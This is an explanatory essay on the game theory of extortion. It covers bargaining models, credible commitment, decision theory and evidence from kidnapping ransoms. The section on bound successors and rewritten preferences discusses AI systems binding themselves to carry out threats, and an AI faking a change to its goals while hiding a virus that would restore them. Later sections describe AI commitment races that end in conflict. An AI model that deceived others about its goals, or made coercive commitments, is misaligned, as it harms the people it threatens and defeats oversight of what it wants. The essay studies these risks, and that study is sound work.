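*Non-coercive extortion in game theory* (Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues, 2025) models an extorter who can make a binding, take-it-or-leave-it demand for a fee. She harms the target indirectly, by promising to reward another player for doing something that happens to hurt him. Suppose Carol would earn $400 more by opening a shop in the next town than by opening one opposite Bob's. If Alice commits to giving her $500 for choosing the site opposite Bob, and the competition would cost him $10,000, he should accept any fee below $10,000. The highest such fee is roughly twice what Nash's model predicts for the same cost and harm.

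The arrangement also shows how a high threat ratio can arise without any destructive technology. Alice's reward only has to outweigh Carol's preference for the other town, so a little over $400 is enough, however much Bob stands to lose. Ramírez and colleagues analyze only games with a single predictable outcome both before and after the reward, but in many real situations the target couldn't be sure that refusing would lead to the harm.

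Diffractor objects that if Bob refuses and talks collapse, pressing the button isn't Alice's best response. She declared that she would press it, but only because she expected Bob to give in and split the savings. If negotiations sometimes failed in practice, she would soon wish she had declared something else. Diffractor therefore suggests a disagreement point at which each party does what is best for itself, given what the other is doing. After a breakdown, Alice does best by keeping her $500, so both would keep their $10,000 and Bob would owe her nothing.

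Rejecting Nash's answer means giving up one of the axioms that lead to it. Diffractor traces the problem to the assumption that having more options can never leave a player with less. If a natural accident were about to press Alice's button, and she could stop it only with a payment from Bob, he might reasonably pay. The axiom implies that she should get at least as much when she can also simply choose not to press it, but Bob may be unwilling to pay her in that case.

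Diffractor calls the proposed replacement "fairly dissatisfying". Many games have several outcomes at which each party is doing its best, so the parties would still have to argue over which one counts, and with more than two players there are several ways to set up the calculation. One commenter defended Nash's disagreement point, arguing that if an agent can choose its whole policy in advance, a policy of doing harm after bargaining breaks down may gain it the most, so it is not absurd to expect the agent to adopt that policy.

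The disagreement is about whether Alice can commit herself to doing something that will hurt her when the time comes. Nash's model and the threshold of one in three both assume that she can. Kohlberg and Neyman acknowledge that a purely competitive analysis would treat such a threat as not credible and predict no payment, while Ramírez and colleagues stipulate that their extorter follows through "despite having no rational incentive to do so". So the $4,750 is best read as what a threat might earn if the coercer can commit to carrying it out.

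In Nash's model the parties always reach agreement, so nobody carries out a threat. Actual bargaining often involves some destruction. Dasgupta and Maskin (2007), in *Bargaining and Destructive Power*, mention a terrorist who kills a hostage when the deadline passes. They model negotiators who can each destroy some of the possible agreements before a deal, as when workers in a dispute let the company's machinery go without maintenance. Their negotiators settle in the first round because both can foresee where further destruction would lead. In a related model by Manzini (1999), in *Strategic bargaining with destructive power*, one side can permanently damage what the two are bargaining over. She found a "harming" equilibrium, with a sequence of damages, as well as the ordinary bargaining outcome.

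### Choosing the size of a threat

Alice's $500 bought four times as much harm when she switched her threat from money to animals, but a larger threat won't always cost the same as a smaller one. Baumann considers a coercer that can choose how much harm to threaten. He notes that a bigger threat lowers both r1 and r2 but leaves t unchanged. He suspects that coercers wouldn't always choose the biggest threat available, but leaves the formal analysis to others.

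Suppose that each dollar of harm costs Alice five cents to inflict, so t stays at 20, and that she demands $1,000. If she threatens $2,000 of harm, Bob should pay only if he thinks the chance of follow-through is above 50 per cent. Carrying out the threat would cost her $100, so she needs only a 9 per cent chance that he will pay. If she threatens $40,000 of harm, Bob should pay if he thinks the chance of follow-through is above 2.5 per cent, but carrying out the threat would cost her $2,000, so she needs a 67 per cent chance that he will pay.

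A larger threat can therefore make up for doubt about whether the coercer will follow through, but it does more harm if it fails. If Bob is certain that Alice is committed to following through, she only needs to threaten slightly more than $1,000 of harm, and more adds nothing. If he thinks there is only a 5 per cent chance that she will, she has to threaten more than $20,000. Even that may not work, because Alice has more reason to abandon a threat that would hurt her more to carry out. If quadrupling the harm makes Bob think she is a quarter as likely to follow through, she gains nothing.

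A coercer who cannot threaten a smaller harm can get a similar effect by threatening only a chance of the larger one. Alice might commit to pressing the original button with a probability of one in five if Bob refuses. Bob would then expect to lose $2,000 by refusing, still more than the $1,000 she wants, and each refusal would cost her $100 on average instead of $500.

In Nash's model she has less reason to economise, since nobody refuses. At five cents per dollar of harm, the predicted payment rises with the size of the threat until the harm reaches about $21,000, when the payment takes everything Bob owns. The earlier result didn't depend on getting $40,000 of harm for only $500, because at $2,000 the formula still gives a payment of $19,000, well beyond what he owns. The target would keep some of his money only if the cost of harm rose steeply with its size or the coercer ran out of ways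 to produce it.

### Counterthreats

If Bob has a button of his own, carrying out the threat can cost Alice more. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann gives Bob a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If Bob is certain to press it whenever Alice presses hers, carrying out her threat effectively costs her $2,500 and harms him by $11,000. Baumann allows Bob's wealth to fall below zero. At the original demand of $1,000, r1 falls from 2 to 0.4 and t from 20 to 4.4. To break even, Alice now needs a 71 per cent chance that Bob will pay.

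The counterthreat makes Bob slightly less willing to refuse. Retaliating would cost him money too, so his threshold for giving in falls from one in ten to one in eleven. The counterthreat protects him only if it stops Alice from making or carrying out her threat.

How well it does so depends on whether she can change her demand. Under Nash's rule, the predicted payment falls only from $4,750 to ($11,000 − $2,500)/2 = $4,250. A demand of $4,250 would raise r1 back to 1.7, and she would need only a 37 per cent chance of payment. So a counterthreat that makes a small demand unattractive may lead the coercer to ask for more. To reduce the predicted payment to zero, Bob needs a counterthreat, such as an identical button, that would harm Alice more than him by as much as her threat would harm him more than her.

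Baumann's real-world example is the Cold War. Threatening "give us money or we drop a nuclear bomb on you" made little sense when the victim could answer in kind, even though a modest sum would have been a small price for avoiding such immense harm.

Bob or the law could also punish Alice for making a threat, whether or not she carries it out. A penalty of $300 for any threat would raise the chance of payment she needs from 33 to 53 per cent at a demand of $1,000, but only to 15 per cent at a demand of $4,750. Baumann notes in a footnote that costs of making threats could lead coercers to increase the size of their threats and demands. A penalty proportional to the demand would avoid this problem.

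Counterthreats also have to be credible. Baumann thinks people find it psychologically easier to commit to retaliation than to extortion. But an outsider may be unable to tell whether someone is preparing threats or counterthreats, and carrying out counterthreats makes the outcome worse for everybody. Bob, for example, would lose $11,000 instead of $10,000.

### Shared values and several victims

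Alice also has more to lose if she cares about what she threatens to harm. Suppose the mistreatment of animals upsets her half as much as it upsets Bob. Carrying out the threat then costs her the equivalent of $20,500, the original $500 plus $20,000 worth of distress. The threat ratio falls from 80 to just under 2. To justify a demand for all of Bob's money, she needs a 67 per cent chance that he will pay.

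Baumann therefore suggests that reducing the differences between agents' values might make extortion less attractive. In Nash's model, the values would have to be very close. If Alice minds the harm half as much as Bob does, she still collects $9,750 of his $10,000. She would have to mind it almost 94 per cent as much as he does to bring the payment below $1,000. Baumann also warns that persuading others to share your values makes coercers more likely to target those values instead of someone else's.

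The other potential victims may matter more than the coercer's own sympathies. Baumann considers a button that takes $1,000 from each of ten people instead of $10,000 from Bob, and he isn't sure whether this would make extortion easier or harder. Two papers by Kohlberg and Neyman give one way to answer. *Games of Threats* (2018) defines a type of game by the threat power each group of players has against everyone outside it. Their 2021 article defines a group's threat power in an actual conflict as the largest lead in total payoff it can guarantee itself over all the others. A player's predicted payoff is an average of the threat powers of all the groups that include the player, with each group size counting equally. With two players, this gives the same answer as Nash's model.

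For the ten victims with $1,000 each, the formula predicts that Alice will collect $2,500 in total, a little over half of what she would get from Bob alone. She collects less because the formula also considers groups in which some of the victims are on her side. Once five of the ten are with her, pressing the button hurts her own side more than the other, so the threat is worthless to that group. If she had ten separate buttons costing $50 each, the victims' numbers would not help them, because she could deal with them one at a time and collect $475 from each, or $4,750 altogether. Harming something that many people care about is more like pressing the single button, since mistreating an animal upsets everyone who minds it at once.

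This result depends on all eleven people reaching an agreement. Baumann expects that some victims would try to let others pay. That might make extortion harder still, because nobody wants to pay and then suffer the harm anyway when someone else refuses.

Several coercers might also threaten the same victim. Baumann imagines a "threat auction" in which coercers try to outdo each other and the victim can't satisfy them all. He tentatively thinks such auctions would work badly for the coercers, because a victim facing many demands has more reason to refuse everyone. Kohlberg and Neyman's study of corrupt regulators suggests the opposite when each regulator has a veto. If many businesses need approval from one regulator, who must approve all of them or none, the formula gives the regulator about a quarter of their output in bribes. If they need approval from two regulators, the two together get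 about 42 per cent, and the combined share approaches the whole output as more regulators hold a veto. If either of two regulators can give the approval alone, together they get only about a twelfth. But the formula assumes that everyone eventually strikes a deal, so it rules out the possibility that Baumann's argument relies on, that the victim refuses everyone.

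## Committing to carry out a threat and committing to refuse

Once Bob has refused to pay the $1,000, pressing the button would cost Alice $500 and gain her nothing. If he expects her to see this, he will refuse, so she has no reason to threaten him.

Shavell and Spier (2002), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, worked out when this reasoning holds. Their threatener can carry out the threat only once, and she can't bind herself to do so if the victim refuses or to hold back if he pays. If doing the harm would leave her worse off, she gets no money. If she would benefit from it, the result depends on whether their dealings have a known last round. When they do, she does the harm and the victim pays nothing, since paying wouldn't stop her. When there is no last round, he may pay her repeatedly, and she holds back because doing the harm would end the payments.

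Alice gains nothing from the harm itself, so to make her threat credible she has to change her situation before Bob answers. She could make sure other targets are watching, use most of the necessary resources in advance, hand the decision to something that will carry out the threat if he refuses, or change what she wants.

### Reputation and advance investment

Stuart Armstrong, in *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, imagines a coercer with twenty targets. If one of them resists, the coercer hurts him, and the other nineteen learn that the threats are real. The coercer may even hope that somebody resists, because it can then carry out a single threat and collect in full from nineteen people, when otherwise it might have got grudging part-payments from all twenty.

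Suppose Alice demands $1,000 from each of twenty targets, including Bob, and each owns what Bob owns. Spending $500 to hurt Bob is worthwhile if it makes each of the other nineteen at least 2.6 percentage points more likely to pay. If she had only one other target, hurting Bob would have to make that target at least 50 points more likely to pay.

Refusing therefore protects Bob less when other targets are watching. Even if he has shown that he never gives in, Alice may attack him to impress them. The incentives reverse when one target faces many coercers, as a government does when it refuses to negotiate with terrorists. Such a target has good reason to refuse even if it suffers great harm, because a concession would encourage others to try, and the coercers have no other targets to impress. Where there is one of each, as in the Cold War, Armstrong thinks the outcome depends on individual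 decisions and personalities. Where there are many of each, a coercer may attack or hold back for reasons unrelated to the particular target.

Reputation's weak point is the last target. Alice has nobody left to impress after the twentieth target, so that target can safely refuse. The nineteenth can then see that Alice would gain nothing by hurting him either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier target, back to Bob. In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson developed what is now a standard answer in economics. If the targets think there is a small chance that Alice is someone who always carries out her threats, she can gain by acting like such a person, because backing down once would show that she isn't. Ernesto Dal Bó and his co-authors apply this to a corrupt judge, who has an incentive to become known for giving defendants harsher sentences than they deserve when they don't bribe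 her.

Konrad and Skaperdas (1997), in *Credible threats in extortion*, start instead from what a gang spends before it approaches anyone. Its potential victims are unsure how much it has spent. When there are few of them, the model's only equilibrium (a set of strategies from which nobody gains by departing alone) contains no extortion. As their number grows, that equilibrium disappears, and all the subgame-perfect equilibria that remain involve extortion and some expected loss from violence. A gang that couldn't recover the price of its weapons from three shops might recover it from three hundred, and a shopkeeper who wrongly guesses that the gang is unprepared may refuse to pay.

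Alice could prepare in the same way for her threat to mistreat animals. If she first spends $450 of her $500 on a barn and livestock, following through will cost her only another $50. She would still lose money by following through if nobody else were watching. With nineteen other targets, though, she would need to make each of them only about a quarter of a percentage point more likely to pay to recover the $50. This assumes that they learn something from what she does to Bob. A target who cares about medieval manuscripts and not about animals may wonder whether someone who mistreats animals would go to the trouble of finding manuscripts to burn.

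### Bound successors and rewritten preferences

An audience and a barn give Alice better reasons to follow through, but she could still change her mind. Delegation can remove that option. In its 2026 research agenda on safe Pareto improvements (changes to how agents bargain that make all of them better off), the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that powerful AI systems might commit themselves by deploying subagents with binding instructions that others can audit. Smart contracts, blockchain programs that execute automatically when certain conditions are met, could serve the same purpose. Ramírez and colleagues observe that these contracts let artificial agents make credible commitments, and that this can make extortion easier.

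People have long hired others to carry out their threats, but a hired enforcer might take a bribe from Bob, lose his nerve, or ask Alice whether she really means it. A program with fixed instructions can avoid all three problems if nobody can alter it.

An AI system might also change its own preferences. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) develops a suggestion that the AI researcher Steve Omohundro made in 2008. Nobody would believe threats from an AI that wants only to produce paperclips, because carrying them out would use up resources that could have become paperclips. The AI would do better if it gave itself a strong dislike of breaking its word and let others see the change. It would judge the change by its old goal, expecting to end up with more paperclips. Afterwards, it would carry out its threats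 because it wanted to.

An AI has reason to change its preferences in this way only if it cares how others will treat it and they can at least partly observe its utility function. A single AI far more powerful than everyone else would therefore have no use for the change. Miller and colleagues say that the new preference should lead the victim to expect harm if, and only if, he refuses. If the AI came to enjoy hurting people, its victims would expect to be hurt whether or not they paid, and Shavell and Spier's result suggests that they might then pay nothing. A dislike of breaking its word would meet the requirement, because it covers the implied promise to spare those who pay as well as the threat.

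People can't make their commitments credible at will, but Kokotajlo (2019) writes in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that an AI could "just alter the code". He recalls a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and he asks readers to imagine how badly this would have gone if she could have made any commitment credible. Even the fictional swordsman Inigo Montoya committed his life to revenge only because someone murdered his father.

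AI systems would therefore have their clearest advantage over people in binding successors and rewriting preferences, but proving that they have done so is hard. Today's leading systems are neural networks, and nobody can reliably read their goals from their enormous numbers of parameters. Miller and colleagues point out that an AI would gain most by convincing others that it had changed without changing. It might even change sincerely after hiding a virus that would later restore its old goals. Other agents would know this and look for evidence that is hard to fake. One proposal is for AIs to submit their code to a program that reveals their utility functions and nothing else. Baumann adds, in *Factors of extortion scenarios*, that commitment may be quite difficult to demonstrate if the coercer can carry out the threat only in the distant future, because the coercer then cannot carry out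 part of it straight away, which might otherwise convince the target.

Reputation may be no more useful to AI systems than to people for making commitments credible, and perhaps less. An AI that publicly broke its word could rewrite itself and regain trust, so it has less to lose by breaking it. Miller and colleagues conclude that others would attach less importance to its record. Advance investment seems to work much the same way for an AI as for a gang.

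The tools that help coercers would also be useful for honest dealing. Forethought expects that superintelligence could make iron-clad contracts possible, which would let groups with different values trade without trusting each other. But a contract that reliably binds someone to deliver a benefit could probably also bind them to do harm. Banning such contracts would mean giving up much of the trade that makes Forethought hopeful about bargaining.

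### The case for never conceding

Targets can also commit to refusing. Baumann gives the example of the United States, which has a public policy of never giving in to terrorists' ransom demands. Paying would damage its credibility, so its promise to refuse is more believable. The announcement alone proves little, since every potential target would like coercers to think it never pays.

If Alice can predict what Bob will do, he may not need to announce anything, because she will see that he would refuse and that a threat would gain her nothing. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) examines this argument with a case called mechanical blackmail, taken from earlier work by Soares and Benja Fallenstein. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000. Once the program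 is running, she can't stop it, and the victim can stop it only by sending her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can predict the victim perfectly, and she runs the program only if she foresees that the victim will pay. The question is whether a victim who receives the blackmail letter should pay.

Her answer depends on her decision theory, which is a rule for working out what would happen if she chose differently:

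- Causal decision theory considers only what an action would cause. The program is already running, and paying will stop it, so she pays $1,000 to save $1,000,000.
- Evidential decision theory asks what she should expect given that she takes the action. She has already seen the letter, so she pays here too.
- Functional decision theory treats the choice as the output of a procedure that the blackmailer has also examined. If that procedure led to refusal, the blackmailer would have foreseen this and would never have run the program. So the victim refuses.

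An agent that reliably follows functional decision theory never receives the letter, while agents that follow the other two theories receive it and lose $1,000. Those agents would have paid beforehand for a way to bind themselves to refuse. The choice of theory therefore matters most for agents that have had no chance to bind themselves, perhaps because nobody had thought of the threat.

Yudkowsky and Soares then let the blackmailer make mistakes. Suppose there is a 0.09 per cent chance that she wrongly expects a refuser to pay. Someone who always refuses then loses $900 on average, which is still less than $1,000, so functional decision theory still recommends refusing. It does so even to a victim who is holding the letter and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake, though she will now lose the full $1,000,000. Above an error rate of 0.1 per cent, it recommends paying. (The paper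 gives 0.011 per cent as an example of a rate at which she should pay, but its own arithmetic requires something like 0.11.)

The same calculation applies to other threats. A policy of refusing is worthwhile if refusers face the threat sufficiently less often than payers do, and how much less often depends on the ratio of the demand to the harm. That ratio is one in a thousand for mechanical blackmail. For Alice's demand of $1,000, it is one in ten if she threatens to press the button and one in forty if she threatens to mistreat animals. The worse the harm is compared with the demand, the more accurately coercers must predict how a target will respond for a policy of refusal to be worth its risks.

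Under updateless decision theory, a close relative of functional decision theory, an agent follows whatever policy would have looked best before it learned anything about its situation. Baumann suggests that an updateless target might choose to ignore any evidence that makes a threat more credible. Updatelessness could also restrain coercers. An agent that didn't yet know whether it would be making or receiving threats might decide never to extort anyone, and keep to that even when extortion would benefit it. Baumann adds that this requires the agent's decisions to be strongly enough correlated with those of other agents.

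A causal decision theorist might be unable to commit to carrying out a threat, for the same reason that Alice hesitates once Bob has refused. Targets could then ignore its threats. But it would give in to credible enough threats from others.

### When the coercer ignores a predicted refusal

In mechanical blackmail, the blackmailer does not threaten people who would refuse. Alice could instead commit to threatening everyone, without predicting who will pay, and to following through against everyone who refuses. Refusing would then no longer stop Bob from being threatened. He would lose $1,000 by paying and $10,000 by refusing, so under functional decision theory, applied in the same way, he would pay.

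Baumann considers an extreme case in which both agents can read each other's source code and simulate each other perfectly. He finds two outcomes equally plausible. The target might refuse, and the coercer, foreseeing this, would leave it alone. Or the coercer might verifiably commit to carrying out its threat, and the target, foreseeing this, would give in. He sees no obvious solution, and says it is unclear whether coercers or targets would benefit if both became better at predicting each other.

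If only one side can predict the other, the side that cannot may have the advantage. Baumann reports an argument that advanced AI systems might predict people perfectly while remaining opaque to them. A person who had firmly resolved to refuse could then count on the AI to know it, but the AI could not show its own resolve to the person. This helps only people who really would refuse, because the AI would also know who would give in.

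Those who favour refusing reply that Alice adopted her new policy because she expected some people to give in to it, so giving in encourages others to adopt similar policies. On this view, Bob should refuse a machine that threatens everybody just as he would refuse Alice herself.

Even if Bob commits to refusing threats, he should still get out of the way of a falling boulder, because nobody dropped it to make him move. Coercers therefore have a reason to disguise their threats as hazards that nobody created to influence him. For example, they could build a machine that threatens everyone, then erase all record of why they built it. Bob would have to work out how the machine came to exist, and the same problem makes the default hard to define. Even if he refuses, Alice may still carry out her threat to influence nineteen other people.

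Bob doesn't have to refuse every time. If Alice knows that he gives in at random slightly less than one time in three, her break-even rate, she still expects to lose by threatening him. If she threatens him anyway, he has some chance of avoiding the harm. But to choose the right probability, he has to know what she stands to gain and lose.

Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI could become a poor target for blackmail by making itself strongly dislike giving in, and letting others see that it had done so. This would also protect it against what philosophers call Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger threatens a harm so enormous that giving in seems worthwhile even if the threat is very unlikely to be carried out. For example, an AI that cares only about paperclips might give up some resources because it thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that the stranger can destroy paperclips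 on a cosmic scale.

Specifying what the AI should dislike is difficult. A player who insists on $80 out of $100 seems close to a blackmailer. A player who asks for $50 seems reasonable, and so does a barista who won't hand over a latte until the customer pays $3.95. An AI that refused in all these cases would be safe from blackmail but unable to buy anything. Miller and colleagues add that the AI might want to be able to bribe some of its enemies to join its side.

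Martín Soto argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments, partly because they can get stuck with mistaken initial beliefs. If Bob decides in advance to ignore everything he might learn about coercers, they can't manipulate him through what he learns, but he also can't find out that he was wrong about how many of them would follow through on their threats.

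### Two demands for 60 per cent

If both sides can gain by committing first, both may do so. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines two AIs, each able to lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a contested resource. Because verifying the other's commitment takes time, each may lock in its demand before learning that the other has done the same, and the two demands add up to 120 per cent. If one successor must carry out a threat unless it gets its share, and the other must refuse to settle for less than its own, the threat will be carried out and both sides will lose.

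An example with invented payoffs shows why careful agents might take this risk. Suppose that two uncommitted AIs split a resource evenly. If only one has committed, it demands 60 per cent and the other accepts the remaining 40. If both have committed, they get nothing. Each AI then does better by committing if it thinks the other is less than 20 per cent likely to do so. If each commits with a probability of 20 per cent, they end up in conflict one time in 25. If the demand is 80 per cent instead of 60, the threshold rises to 60 per cent, and AIs that commit with that probability end up in conflict more than one time in three.

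Worse threats should make the AIs more cautious. If conflict left each of them with a loss equal to the value of the whole resource, instead of with nothing, it would make sense for an AI to lock in a 60 per cent demand only when the chance of the other doing the same was below about 7 per cent. This gives some protection, but only if both AIs judge that chance correctly. An AI that badly underestimates how likely its rival is to lock in a demand will lock in its own anyway, and any conflict that follows will be worse.

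The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that an AI could always avoid the problem by committing to its demand only until it learns that the other AI has made an incompatible one. If the other AI knows that a high demand will make its rival give way, it has a strong incentive to make one. Each may therefore decide to make its commitment irrevocable.

Kokotajlo calls this kind of situation a commitment race. He describes agents that choose purely by expected consequences as both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats themselves. Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely control what the others do. Who counts as first depends on whether an agent has learned of the other's commitment by the time it makes its own, which need not match the order in time.

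Even commitments that aren't greedy can cause a disaster. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand for more than Nash's bargaining solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, a rival rule for dividing gains that can give a different answer. When they meet many years later, each sees the other as a bully, and they end up in all-out war. In Miller and colleagues' version, two agents must agree how to divide $100, but both get nothing because each has made itself unable to bear getting less than 80 per cent.

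An obvious objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this. Kokotajlo replies that the race rewards them for committing before they have finished thinking, so they may be less wise when they commit than they will be later. People might also build a crude bargaining policy into an early system, and that policy would then bind its more capable successors. Soto considers the view, which he attributes to Yudkowsky, that superintelligences could surely coordinate to avoid such races. He grants that we should usually expect a superintelligence to solve problems that look impossible to us, but he isn't convinced that it would solve this one. Being good at engineering, or even at ordinary cooperation, doesn't remove the advantage of committing before a rival does.

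Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races will be a big problem and doesn't claim that disastrous commitments are the default outcome. The examples show that even rational agents can end up carrying out threats if they can commit faster than they can check on each other. How often powerful AI systems would be in that position is unknown.

### Coalitions and the law

Refusers can protect people who would have paid. Suppose Alice demands $1,000 from each of many strangers under threat and can't tell who will give in. If more than two-thirds of them would refuse, she expects to lose money, so she has no reason to threaten any of them. If she can tell them apart, she will threaten only those who would pay. AI systems that could read each other's code would therefore lose this protection, unless the refusers were also willing to punish threats against others.

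Baumann suggests that potential targets might form coalitions for this purpose, or pledge to support each other if threatened. Most agents have an interest in making threats harder, since extortion on the whole destroys value, but each would prefer to leave the work to others. An agent that becomes confident it will only make threats and never face them has less reason to join, so a coalition may be easier to form early, before anyone knows who will be strong.

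People can misuse collective punishment too. Barron and Guo (2019), in *The Use and Misuse of Coordinated Punishments*, model an employer who deals with a series of workers, each for a short time. The workers tell each other if she cheats, so later ones can punish her. But a worker who has shirked can still demand pay by threatening to report that she cheated him. Such threats can destroy the cooperation that the reports are meant to protect. Some cooperation returns if everyone can see signs of how hard people worked or what they received. A coalition against coercers would likewise need a way to check accusations, or its members could use false ones to extort each other.

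States can punish coercers more systematically, but harsher penalties don't always help. *Threats and criminal deterrence in several dimensions* (Levmore and Porat, 2017) considers an armed robber who threatens to commit a worse crime unless the victim surrenders. A heavy sentence for robbery discourages people from making the threat. But if robbers face 25 years for the robbery and 30 for shooting someone, a robber whose victim refuses has little more to lose by shooting. Knowing this, the victim is more likely to give in, which makes robbery more profitable. If the sentences are 10 and 30 years, the robber has much more to lose by shooting, so the threat is harder to believe.

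Levmore and Porat also want the law to make victims doubt the coercer's implied promise to leave them alone once they pay. A victim who expects the blackmailer to come back won't pay the first time. This is a reason to set a low penalty for repeating a threat against someone who has already given in, though they say lawmakers should apply the idea cautiously. Policing can also have unexpected effects, and in a second model, Konrad and Skaperdas (1998, *Extortion*) found that gangs may become more active when the police offer more protection.

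Courts can also take away what the coercer gains. As Forethought notes, most legal systems recognise duress, which covers someone who enters a contract unwillingly or with no reasonable alternative. If Alice makes Bob sign over his claim to a distant galaxy, she needs other people to accept that it is now hers. If a court refused to enforce the contract, she would gain nothing from her threat, and the court wouldn't have to catch her mistreating animals. A court couldn't do much about a vote Bob had already cast, or work he had already done for her.

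The court would still have to decide which agreements to set aside, and Forethought doubts that anyone can do this objectively. A rule against threatening to harm the victim would not cover Alice's threat, but a rule against threatening to do anything the other side dislikes would cover far too much. *Extortion and trade negotiations* observes that, under some choices of default, many of the civil rights movement's boycotts would count as extortion. "No reasonable alternative" might equally describe the situation of a traveller in a desert who buys water from the only person who has any.

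The court could ask whether Alice would mistreat the animals if Bob didn't mind, but this would help only if it could establish her reasons. Human courts routinely judge intentions, but an AI system might have rewritten itself so that it really did want to mistreat animals. The court would then have to examine what the system wanted before the change.

Lawmakers could avoid having to define extortion by banning the harm itself, as laws against cruelty to animals do. Such a ban applies whether or not anyone is making a threat, but it is likely to pass only if enough other people share the target's concern. A general rule against extortion would matter most to someone with unusual values, who can't expect a law against the particular thing he dreads.

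## Evidence from kidnapping, ransomware and language models

Kidnappers have made threats like Alice's for centuries. A kidnapper usually has no use for the hostage herself. He holds her because her family, employer or government will give something to get her back, and he would have left her alone if nobody cared. When a government pays for a citizen's release, the kidnapper gets the money by exploiting the government's concern for her, not by taking it from the treasury by force.

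Refusing to make concessions does little to discourage kidnappers who want more than a concession. *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018) describes groups that take hostages to attract attention, to shield themselves from attack or to frighten off foreign investors. Some make a demand they know the government will reject, so that they can murder the hostage and blame the government for its obstinacy.

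A threat can bring in far more money than seizing it by force. The Tupamaros, an urban guerrilla group in Uruguay, needed roughly 30 bank robberies to raise $1 million. According to Jenkins, Argentina's guerrillas could get that much or more from a single kidnapping. Altman's count favoured seizure over threats, but it covered only land.

### Whether concessions bring more kidnappings

The American policy of refusing concessions to terrorist kidnappers dates from 1973, when members of the Black September group murdered the United States ambassador and his deputy in Khartoum. Officials defend the policy mainly as a deterrent. The best statistical support for them comes from Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, who compared groups of countries that differ in how often kidnappers got what they wanted. Jenkins reports the shares of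 cases that ended in concessions:

| Nationality of the hostages | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without the United Kingdom | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries whose governments reportedly pay ransoms | 20.2% | 23.8% |

The early American figure is high partly because other governments made concessions to free Americans and partly because the United States secretly broke its own policy in Lebanon in the 1980s.

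Brandt and colleagues used a Bayesian Poisson changepoint model, which treats kidnappings as random events with an underlying rate and estimates when that rate changed. Between 2001 and 2013, terrorists' successes in negotiation encouraged 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. Over the whole period from 1978 to 2013, the increase was 26 to 57 per cent. In the European Union, concessions raised the median rate by 80 per cent after 2006.

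However, New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), a paper from a Washington think tank, finds no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage. The paper counts hostages by nationality, using a database of 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates had taken since 2001. The largest number, 225, were American, followed by 148 Italians, 143 French and 137 British. The United States and Britain, the two countries that most firmly refuse to pay, rank first and fourth.

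These counts don't adjust for how many Americans or Italians were in dangerous places to begin with. The changepoint study avoids that problem by following each group over time, but other things also changed, including wars and who was doing the kidnapping. Neither method can show what would have happened to the same country under a different policy.

Both results could be right. Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton's 2015 report for West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, as summarised by Jenkins, found that jihadist groups often kidnap whoever they happen to find. Nationality seemed to affect what happened to hostages afterwards, but not who was taken. If so, a ransom for an Italian could persuade a group to kidnap more foreigners, some of whom would be American. Paying would then put other countries' citizens at risk, and a country that refused to pay would get only part of the benefit of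 refusing.

Refusing to pay ransoms also endangers hostages. New America found that 43 per cent of American hostages had died, were still captive or were unaccounted for, compared with 19 per cent of all Western hostages. Jihadist groups freed 81 per cent of their hostages from the European Union (again excluding the United Kingdom), 33 per cent of the British and 25 per cent of the Americans.

Suppose a government cares only about how many of its own citizens end up dead or missing, and that its policy accounts for the whole gap between 43 and 19 per cent. To be justified, refusing to pay would then have to cut the number of citizens taken by about 56 per cent. Brandt and colleagues credit American and British refusals with avoiding an 87 per cent increase in kidnappings, equivalent to a cut of about 47 per cent. That is slightly less than the cut required. The case for refusing is stronger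 if one also counts the people a terrorist group can attack with the ransom, or if part of the gap reflects jihadists' particular hostility to Americans, as Jenkins thinks it does.

Evidence on what ransom money pays for is limited. Insight Threat Intelligence's *How Much Bang for the Buck?* summarises a 2025 article by Tim Lohse and Andreas Nyga, who compared attacks by two jihadist groups in West Africa between 2017 and 2023. After two ransom payments to one of the groups, the number or intensity of its attacks rose within about 90 days. Two payments are too few to support a general rule, and the group may have had other new income at the time.

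A larger study suggests that the effect of concessions may change direction as they become more common. Arin, Feess and colleagues (2019), in *Negotiating with Terrorists*, analysed 1,435 hostage events in 125 countries between 1978 and 2005. As the share of events in which terrorists negotiated successfully rose to about 20 per cent, later terrorist events became more frequent. Above that level, further concessions tended to reduce them. The study measured terrorism of all kinds, so the finding doesn't directly contradict the changepoint study, but it counts against the view that each extra concession must make things worse. It also suggests that a government which usually refuses but occasionally gives in may face more terrorism than one that always refuses or one that concedes more often.

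### Refusals that kidnappers don't believe

A policy of refusal can deter only those who know about it and believe it. Jenkins doubts that many kidnappers do. The American government sold arms to Iran to get hostages out of Lebanon, American families have always been free to pay ransoms, and other governments have made concessions on Americans' behalf. According to the foreword to his paper, even when soldiers rescued hostages, terrorists elsewhere chose to believe that the rescue was a story made up to hide a payment.

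Kidnappers may not know a captive's nationality until they have seized her, let alone what her government would do. This is a serious practical problem for the theory that a target can avoid threats by being the sort of agent that never pays. In mechanical blackmail, by contrast, the blackmailer reads the victim's decision procedure perfectly.

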